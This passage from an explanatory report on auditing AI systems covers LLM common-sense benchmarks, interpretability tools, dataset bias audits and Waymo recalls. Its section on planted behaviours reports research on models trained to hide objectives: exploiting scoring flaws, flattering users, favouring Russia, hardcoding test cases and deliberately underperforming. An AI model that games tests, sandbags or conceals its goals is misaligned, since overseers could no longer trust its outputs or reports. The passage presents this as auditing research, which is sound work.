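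They also measured how distance affects the answer. For seven models with downloadable weights, they calculated the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at distances to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is right at every distance because the car has to be there. Six of the models gave "walk" the higher probability over short distances and switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car raised the probability of "drive", but not enough to make it the more probable answer at short distances.

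The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its preference still grew with distance. It only slightly favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so it seems to have been right about the car wash because it leaned towards driving in general. In Opper's test, which required a reason, the same model was right in one of ten runs.

### Longer reasoning and better prompts

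IBM scientist Chris Hay argues in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. The more text a model can write before it answers, the more likely it is to get the answer right.

Tang's BrainBench results give this modest support. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. It seemed to help a lot with social situations and to hurt GPT-5.4 on simple physics, where its score fell by 26.7 points. But these category changes are based on very few answers. Tang reports running each question ten times but also reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs of 100 questions. Each category has five questions, so with three runs, a fall of 26.7 points is four answers out of 15.

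Instructions can make a much bigger difference. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no instructions, the model was never right. Details about the user, including where the car was parked, raised accuracy to 30%. An instruction to write out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%, and combining the two raised it to 95%. Jo argues that the instruction works because it makes the model state the goal, a clean car, before it chooses an answer.

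*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction alone, the model was right in all 100 trials. When the instruction was part of a long prompt from a real product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and six of 20 with another. A company that tested the instruction by itself would have expected a perfect score from its product.

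Prompts that improve ordinary scores may only make a model more cautious. One prompt that Li and colleagues tried raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions where a constraint mostly applied, but it didn't improve the model's selectivity. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model that they had planned to test, only one showed an improvement. Jo asked only the version where driving is right, so the prompts in that study could also have raised scores just by encouraging driving. In the follow-up, however, every response to the instruction alone also mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the instruction probably did more than encourage driving.

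### Variants and repeated runs

In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) built a test from one family problem, in which the solver is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

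The researchers varied the problem without changing its structure or difficulty. Many models that scored highly on standard tests were almost never right, and they often gave plausible explanations for their wrong answers. In most of the leading models, accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem. The models had no such trouble with control problems of a similar form, so an inability to read the sentences or numbers can't explain the errors. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did clearly better but were still unstable. The reasoning models named in the summary of the results, DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, are now old.

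BrainBench is broader, with 20 categories of five questions each. Of the eight models Tang tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best in English, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did worst, at 39.7%. The hardest categories, each with an average score of 40%, were physical constraints like the boat's and questions about what someone can see from a particular place. Models' answers also varied between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 74.3% of the time but got only 58% of the questions right on every run.

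Inconsistency persists in the newest models. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts arranged in families of four. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but on average they got only 85.8% of families right across all the variants and repeated runs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

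Of these errors, 73% involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and only 16 of the prompts come under everyday physical reasoning. Most of the errors therefore weren't failures of common sense as the term is used here. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

Some visual questions require everyday knowledge. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from the AI company Elorian, includes a photograph of library shelves and asks whether two more books would fit. They would fit in the gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian chose this example to illustrate its test, so the example shows that such mistakes still happen but not how common they are.

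### Choosing questions that models fail

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest recent scores. Each of its 1,145 questions is a request for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and includes numbers that could lead a model to calculate. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and not supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

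Missing knowledge explains only some of the failures. In 44% of its responses, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway. When the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the relevant fact, models that had done this could usually supply it.

The low scores are partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose their questions. They had a strong model attempt every draft. If it failed and the wording sounded natural, the draft could go into the test. If it succeeded, another model rewrote the question to hide the problem better. Up to five versions of each scenario made it into the final set, so the 1,145 questions cover far fewer separate situations. They say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

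Scores depend heavily on the choice of questions and the form of the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity in the experiment by Li and colleagues, giving the cautious answer 99% of the time when it was needed, but it scored 14.4% in the test by Wu and colleagues. Li and colleagues offered two options, one of them right, and didn't select questions for difficulty. Wu and colleagues asked for a plan, and the model had to object without being prompted. A rate of common-sense failure exists only for a particular set of questions, so neither figure can be treated as the model's general rate.

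### SimpleBench and the human baseline

Whether a score is bad depends on how well people do on the same questions. SimpleBench has just over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording, each with six options. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a human baseline of 83.7%, the average score of nine people. A model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*.

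Early models scored far below the human baseline. According to SimpleBench, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 76.4%. Some models seem to have passed the baseline since then. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, puts Claude Fable 5.1 first with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro second with 86.5%. GPT-6 Astra was just below the baseline at 83.6%. Tabbit couldn't recheck these scores later that month. But the introduction on SimpleBench's own page still puts the human baseline above every tested model and lists Claude Fable as the top model with 81.9%. The September copy gives that score to the older Claude Fable 5, so the introduction may predate the newer results.

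Even if the newer scores are right, a lead of 2.9 points over nine people means little. Tabbit reports that each person answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the baseline would run from about 79% to 89%. Differences between the participants, the best of whom scored 95.4%, would widen it further. The participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, they had about three minutes per question, and the organisers warned them to expect tricks. The leading models now do about as well as this small group under those conditions.

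### Ambiguous questions and human mistakes

The user in the car wash question says that the purpose is to wash the car, and some of the wrong answers suggest that models had considered the sensible reading. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking. Even so, some people blamed the question for being unclear. IBM's Marina Danilevsky makes the broader point that people can also be led into answers the questioner doesn't want.

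The complaint is stronger against some other questions. One BrainBench question is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call their provider. The official answer is to call, but anyone with mobile data could do either. Tang had no formal human baseline, so it is unknown how many people would disagree with the official answers. On three of the questions, no model ever gave the official answer. Those three may expose a weakness that all the models share, or they may be bad questions.

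A common-sense failure is supposed to be a mistake that almost any adult would avoid, but more than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's survey recommended walking to the car wash. The question may be harder than it looks, or people may have pressed one of two buttons without much thought. People's scores, like models' scores, depend on the test conditions. The raters recruited by Li and colleagues did much better, but they were trained volunteers answering questions chosen partly because raters agreed on them.

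*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examined a claim that models lag behind people in understanding very simple statements, and concluded that the original research had overestimated people and underestimated models. People and the weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invite an inference a speaker might reasonably intend. A fair comparison therefore has to give people and models the same questions under similar conditions. If a question hasn't been tested on people, its writer's belief that it is easy is weak evidence that people would find it easy.

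### Questions that enter the training data

Once a question becomes famous, training data will probably include both the question and its answer. Danilevsky says that the car wash question no longer works because "it's been learned." A newer model's right answer to the car wash question is therefore poor evidence that the model would handle the boat question. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that leaked test questions may also help explain why models that failed the Alice problem did so well on standard tests.

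One defence against memorisation is to keep most test questions private. SimpleBench has published only ten of its questions, and Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of theirs. Another defence is to change a question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. For example, a model that has learned to recommend driving to the car wash will also recommend it to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there.

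Automatic graders can make a related mistake. Li and colleagues found that when a language model grader was told the hidden constraint, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong on questions where the constraint no longer applied. Testers should check automatic graders on questions with and without the constraint.

### From puzzles to failures in use

A stress test estimates how often a model fails when a trap is present. To predict failures in use, a company also needs to know how often its users' requests contain traps. A model that fails on half of all traps will fail on one request in 200 if one request in 100 contains a trap, but on only one in 20,000 if one in 10,000 does. None of these tests measures how often traps occur, and most use questions chosen because models were likely to get them wrong.

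The consequences also vary. If a chatbot advises someone to walk to the car wash, they will notice the mistake by the time they arrive, but an automated system may act on a bad answer before anyone sees it, and a driverless car's mistake may leave no time to correct it.

A company can learn more about its own risk by sampling real requests from its records, changing details that shouldn't matter, and running both versions through the complete product, including the long prompt that made such a difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It can run these invariance tests on thousands of requests, but they will miss any mistake the model makes on both versions. Someone still has to read the answers to find those mistakes.

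## Evidence from inside the model and its training data

Paired-input tests and stress tests check for failures that someone already suspects. Inspecting a model can suggest a failure that nobody thought to test for, as when the pneumonia team read the rule about asthma. Large neural networks have no readable rules, so to find out what a model relies on, researchers estimate which parts of an input matter most, study the model's internal calculations, or search its training data for shortcuts.

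### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Four years before CheckList, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. Suppose a classifier decides that an online post is about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME looks for the reason as follows:

1. Make many copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted.
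2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives for "atheism".
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original post.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts these probabilities from the presence or absence of a few words.

The best formula is the one that minimises this total over all the copies:

*closeness to the original × (classifier's probability − formula's probability)²*

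In an invented example, a classifier gives a post a 95% probability of being about atheism. The probability is 35% without the word "Posting", 90% without "God", and 30% without either. These figures fit a formula that starts at 30% and adds 60 percentage points if "Posting" is present and 5 if "God" is present. The prediction therefore depends mostly on "Posting", a word from the message header.

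LIME needs only black-box access, since each altered copy of the input is in effect one half of a paired-input test. The program tries deleting every word, so nobody has to choose which one to change. For pictures, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a real classifier for the same task, with 94% held-out accuracy. It relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the original test but 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. People with no machine learning expertise were good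 at picking the better one when they saw explanations of a few predictions from each.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. They gave it 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to call any animal in front of snow a wolf. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which patches of each picture had influenced its predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

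This result is encouraging, but the students saw the same pictures twice, and no comparison group saw them again without the explanations. The flaw was also easy to recognise once the snow was highlighted. Recognising a hospital's metal token on an X-ray might require knowing what the token is.

Like the imitation models that Rudin criticises, LIME's formula may misrepresent the model it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on readable models, where they knew which features mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of them. They acknowledge that it may fail if a model behaves in a complicated way even close to the input being explained. It also can't find a reason that its building blocks don't capture. For example, no single patch of a sepia photograph explains why a classifier calls it "retro".

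### Heat maps and the horse photographs

Saliency maps, which Rudin criticised as too vague, are also called heat maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. This method starts from the model's score for an answer such as "horse" and works backwards through the model. At each layer it divides the score among the units that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score, and the map shows each one as a colour. Unlike LIME, this method requires white-box access.

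The researchers compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses, but for some photographs the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the picture's source.

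About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that tags were much more common on horse photographs than on others. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. The test set came from the same source, so recognising the tag also improved the test score.

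Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some pictures to test whether the tag affected the answer, which a heat map alone doesn't prove. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's preference for "horse" but had almost no effect on the neural network. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Anyone with black-box access could have run these paired-input tests, but the heat map suggested which detail to change.

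Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow, and people can miss things. The researchers wrote a program that groups similar heat maps, so a person can look at a few typical ones. It sorted the older classifier's horse pictures into four groups by what the classifier relied on: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in an upright picture, or a tag in a wide one.

The program also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the more sensible of the two. The network accepts only square pictures, so its developers had filled in the borders of pictures that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the filled borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use this. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its answers. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories of picture.

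### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. The first replaces the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, erasing what it has learned. The second trains a model on pictures with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the examples. A useful heat map should change substantially in both tests.

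Simple gradient maps, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output, passed both checks, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", so someone judging the maps by eye could easily accept them as explanations.

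*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of such checks depend on the task. It tested guided backpropagation on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The method highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The checks therefore don't show that the method is always useless. But the paper also acknowledges that the correct map for a picture is generally unknown, so passing a check doesn't prove that a map is accurate.

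The finding about horse photographs holds despite these doubts because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing pictures. An auditor who has only a heat map should treat it as a suggestion about what to test.

### Directions inside a language model

Heat maps show which parts of an input affect a model's output, but not what information the model takes from them. A hiring model might use the name of a college as a sign of academic ability or of race, and a heat map would highlight the same words in either case. To distinguish between such explanations, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes an input. Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of these numbers. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible lists, so a model may represent one résumé as further than another along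 a line from "male" to "female".

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used such directions to reduce bias in hiring decisions. The researchers first measured the bias by giving models real résumés from information technology workers and changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, which seemed to work when the prompts were simple. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and text about its culture from its careers page, the share of applicants the models would interview differed by up to 12 percentage points between racial or gender groups. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men.

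The effects of the prompts were hard to predict. When the prompts included details about Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to give brief reasons first, then returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same after they deleted those statements.

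Reading the models' chain of thought did not expose these unverbalized biases. The researchers searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which changing the name changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and again found none. Claude accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that skills from government work would transfer to Meta. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

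To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations. The procedure for race was:

1. **Average each group.** Run the model on invented descriptions of people that differ in whether the person is Black or white. At each layer, calculate the average activations for each group.
2. **Find the direction.** Subtract one average from the other.
3. **Whiten it.** Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, so that a few numbers with very large swings don't dominate. Then scale the result to a length of 1 and call it *u*.
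4. **Find the midpoint.** Measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, and call the point halfway between them *b*.
5. **Move every activation to the midpoint.** While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation *v* with

*v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*

Here *v·u* is the activation's position along *u*. Suppose one group's average position is 6 and the other's is 2, so *b* is 4. The edit moves an activation at 7 back by 3 and an activation at 1 forward by 3, so both end up at 4 and are otherwise unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every layer and every word.

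They chose the midpoint because a simpler edit, which moved everything to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example above, zero is lower than either group's average, so the simpler edit would produce values that rarely occur in the model. Whitening also reduced the damage to these models' general abilities.

The edit brought every gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1. Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to four models with downloadable weights, since outsiders can't change the activations of a commercial model such as GPT-4o. Two of the four lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge. The other two, both Gemma-3 models, lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

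The edit probably had another side effect, making Gemma-3 12B less strict with everyone. In the realistic setting, the share of applicants the model accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but this one seems too large for that. If the model had favoured both Black applicants and women by 12 points, raising everyone to the rate for Black women would have increased the average acceptance rate by 12 points, not 13.5.

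### Why a successful edit is evidence of cause

Finding an attribute inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging models, shows how clearly one model's representations of chest X-rays separate men from women. Men's and women's chests look different, so a model could represent sex without it affecting a diagnosis. Detection methods can also raise false alarms. Three of the toolkit's 12 methods flagged problems in artificial data that had none, but there were no false alarms when at least seven methods had to agree.

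An edit is better evidence because, like a paired-input test, it changes the attribute and keeps everything else the same. If the gap in interview rates then disappears, something along the edited direction was contributing to it.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on résumés with a college affiliation. Some versions of each résumé mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse. A paired-input test can't explain this preference, because colleges differ in more than the race of their students. But the edit greatly reduced the gap, even though the researchers had derived it from invented descriptions that used names to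 indicate race, so the models were probably treating the college as a sign of race.

The edit may have removed more than race, since the direction came from names, which can also suggest class. An auditor could also make equally large edits in random directions, to check whether any edit of that size shrinks the gap. A failed edit would be hard to interpret too, because a model may represent race in a way that no single direction captures. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose method removed only about half of the racial bias in two small models and didn't carry over well to new prompts.

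Ideally, auditors could inspect a model that seems fair and predict whether it will become biased in use. Karvonen and Marks tried this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can often interpret. Models seemed to show more bias later, in realistic settings, when more of the features that most influenced the decision related to race or gender. But Karvonen and Marks had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they drew no firm conclusion. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

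### Shortcuts in the training data

Auditors can also look for shortcuts before anyone trains a model. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a collection of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often included a ruler to track a tumour's growth. A model could learn to associate rulers with cancer, then fail on a photograph a patient takes with a phone.

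G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, searches for such patterns. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that an attribute is a likely shortcut only if it helps predict the label (utility) and a model can recognise it in the input (detectability). A ruler that appears equally often with harmless and cancerous moles is useless as a shortcut. The name of the clinic may predict cancer very well, but a model can't exploit it if nothing in the picture reveals it.

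Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

*utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)*

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of the pictures show cancer, so the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If half of the pictures contain a ruler, and 80% of those show cancer compared with 20% of the rest, knowing about the ruler reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits. The ruler's utility is then 0.28. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories.)

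To measure detectability, the tool trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the picture and calculates how much the predictions reveal about the attribute's true value. A model might predict "ruler" just by recognising cancer. To prevent this where the disease itself affects the picture, the tool trains one model on the cancerous cases and another on the harmless ones.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs:

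| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year the picture was taken | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.87 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

The original size of the image file mattered, probably because it indicates which camera or clinic the picture came from. Few doctors would expect this. Traces of the original size remained even after the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions.

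To estimate how much a shortcut could harm performance, researchers added an artificial mark to the pictures that was as strongly correlated with the diagnosis as the real attribute was. They trained a model on these pictures, then reversed the correlation in the test pictures. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2, a large drop. This is a worst case, because the mark was completely detectable and such a complete reversal is unlikely in real clinics.

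The tool also works on text. Researchers had labelled 5,201 extracts from medical records for stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks on this data, the medical specialty was a more useful predictor than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the data were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

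The utility of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour didn't predict cancer in this collection. A model trained on the pictures could still do worse on dark skin, and even if the model were readable, someone would have to compare its error rates across skin colours to find out. In a simulated clinical audit, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* found significant gender bias in a readable logistic regression but not in a black-box model.

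A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. Age, for instance, may be a legitimate clue to cancer. Drenkow and colleagues say that experts have to judge which attributes are reasonable, and that the results are hypotheses to test later.

The G-AUDIT paper also claims that the tool could have found shortcuts that researchers had discovered by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays. This is true only if someone has recorded which images have a watermark, since G-AUDIT can measure only the attributes it is given. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified almost invisible marks, but its developers had inserted the marks themselves and knew where they were. Nobody had listed the tags on the horse photographs, so G-AUDIT would have missed them unless another recorded attribute, such as the photographer's name, had revealed them.

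### Searching for a planted behaviour

In the demonstrations above, researchers usually knew roughly what kind of problem they were looking for. A harder test is to hide a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model trained to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the hidden objective. In a separate experiment by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

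Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that a blind search can work, but four teams are too few to establish which kinds of access auditors need. People also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of people and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to disclose it. In each run, the agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

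With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none required looking inside the model. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts that made the target continue plain text, finish an answer the auditor had started, or write the user's side of a conversation.

One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent testing the model rarely discovered this through chat, and the white-box tools didn't help. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

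White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost four points on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

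The agent may also fail to use a helpful clue from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

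The best tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but they also need control over the conversation's format, which a company's public chat page normally doesn't offer. An outside auditor limited to that page would be closer to the agent that could only chat, which failed nearly two thirds of the time.

It is also unclear how well any of these tools would find a fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals. A fault that a model picks up gradually from ordinary training data may be spread more widely and be harder to find.

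## Evidence from incidents and monitoring after launch

Tests and inspections depend on someone choosing what to examine before a system makes a mistake. Field evidence is what people learn from the cases that arise once the system is in use, which nobody selected in advance. It comes from complaints, incident databases, recalls, the system's own logs and live pilots.

People can complain about a system without having access to it. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 times that driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had illegally passed stopped school buses. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it had a software fix.

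Incident databases collect such events in searchable form. One record in the AI Incident Database (2026) covers 13 Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones, and its source is Waymo's recall filing. Counting records would therefore count the 13 events as one, and citing both the record and the filing would use the same evidence twice.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice that its product has a safety defect. In the US, the manufacturer files a report with NHTSA that describes the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software. Logs are a system's records of its inputs and outputs, and outsiders rarely get to read them. In a live pilot, an organisation runs a system on real cases for a limited time before deciding whether to adopt it.

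A single event can reveal a common-sense failure, as when a bus driver sees a self-driving car go past flashing red lights, but it seldom reveals bias. Complaints and incident reports are therefore more useful for finding common-sense failures than for finding bias, which usually takes logs or a pilot to detect.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recalls since late 2025 are the best-documented case of common-sense failures in a deployed system. The vehicle counts below can't be added together because each recall covers most or all of the same growing fleet.

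| Recall | Vehicles | What some cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for flood water on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final fix to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | New software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a fix to follow |
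| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

Waymo explained the school bus failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way. Almost any adult knows that a school bus with flashing lights has stopped for children and doesn't need anyone to clear the way.

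The feature had not caused this failure before the release, so testing the feature alone could have missed it. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the company widely deployed the release. A car had slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued driving. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause, and by 17 November every affected car had new software. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

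The failure continued after it was diagnosed, although the case had until then fit the view that insiders can diagnose a failure that outsiders can only observe. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but Austin's schools reported five more incidents that November. The schools' count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

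In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that one car in Austin stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no school bus citations since March. The lack of citations is only weak evidence that the failure has stopped, since the first known case didn't lead to a citation either.

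Waymo's comparison with human drivers also requires knowing how often its cars met a stopped school bus, a figure the school district doesn't have. Austin's first 19 violations would mean a failure rate of 1% if there were 1,900 such encounters, but 0.01% if there were 190,000. Complaints provide a count of failures, but usually only the operator knows the number of encounters.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

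On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, then slowed down but kept going. The mistake was in how the car responded to what it had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers an earlier recall over Waymo cars' collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which people find easy to avoid. No one was injured in those collisions.

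The freeway failures began in the same month as the flood. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said this happened because the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

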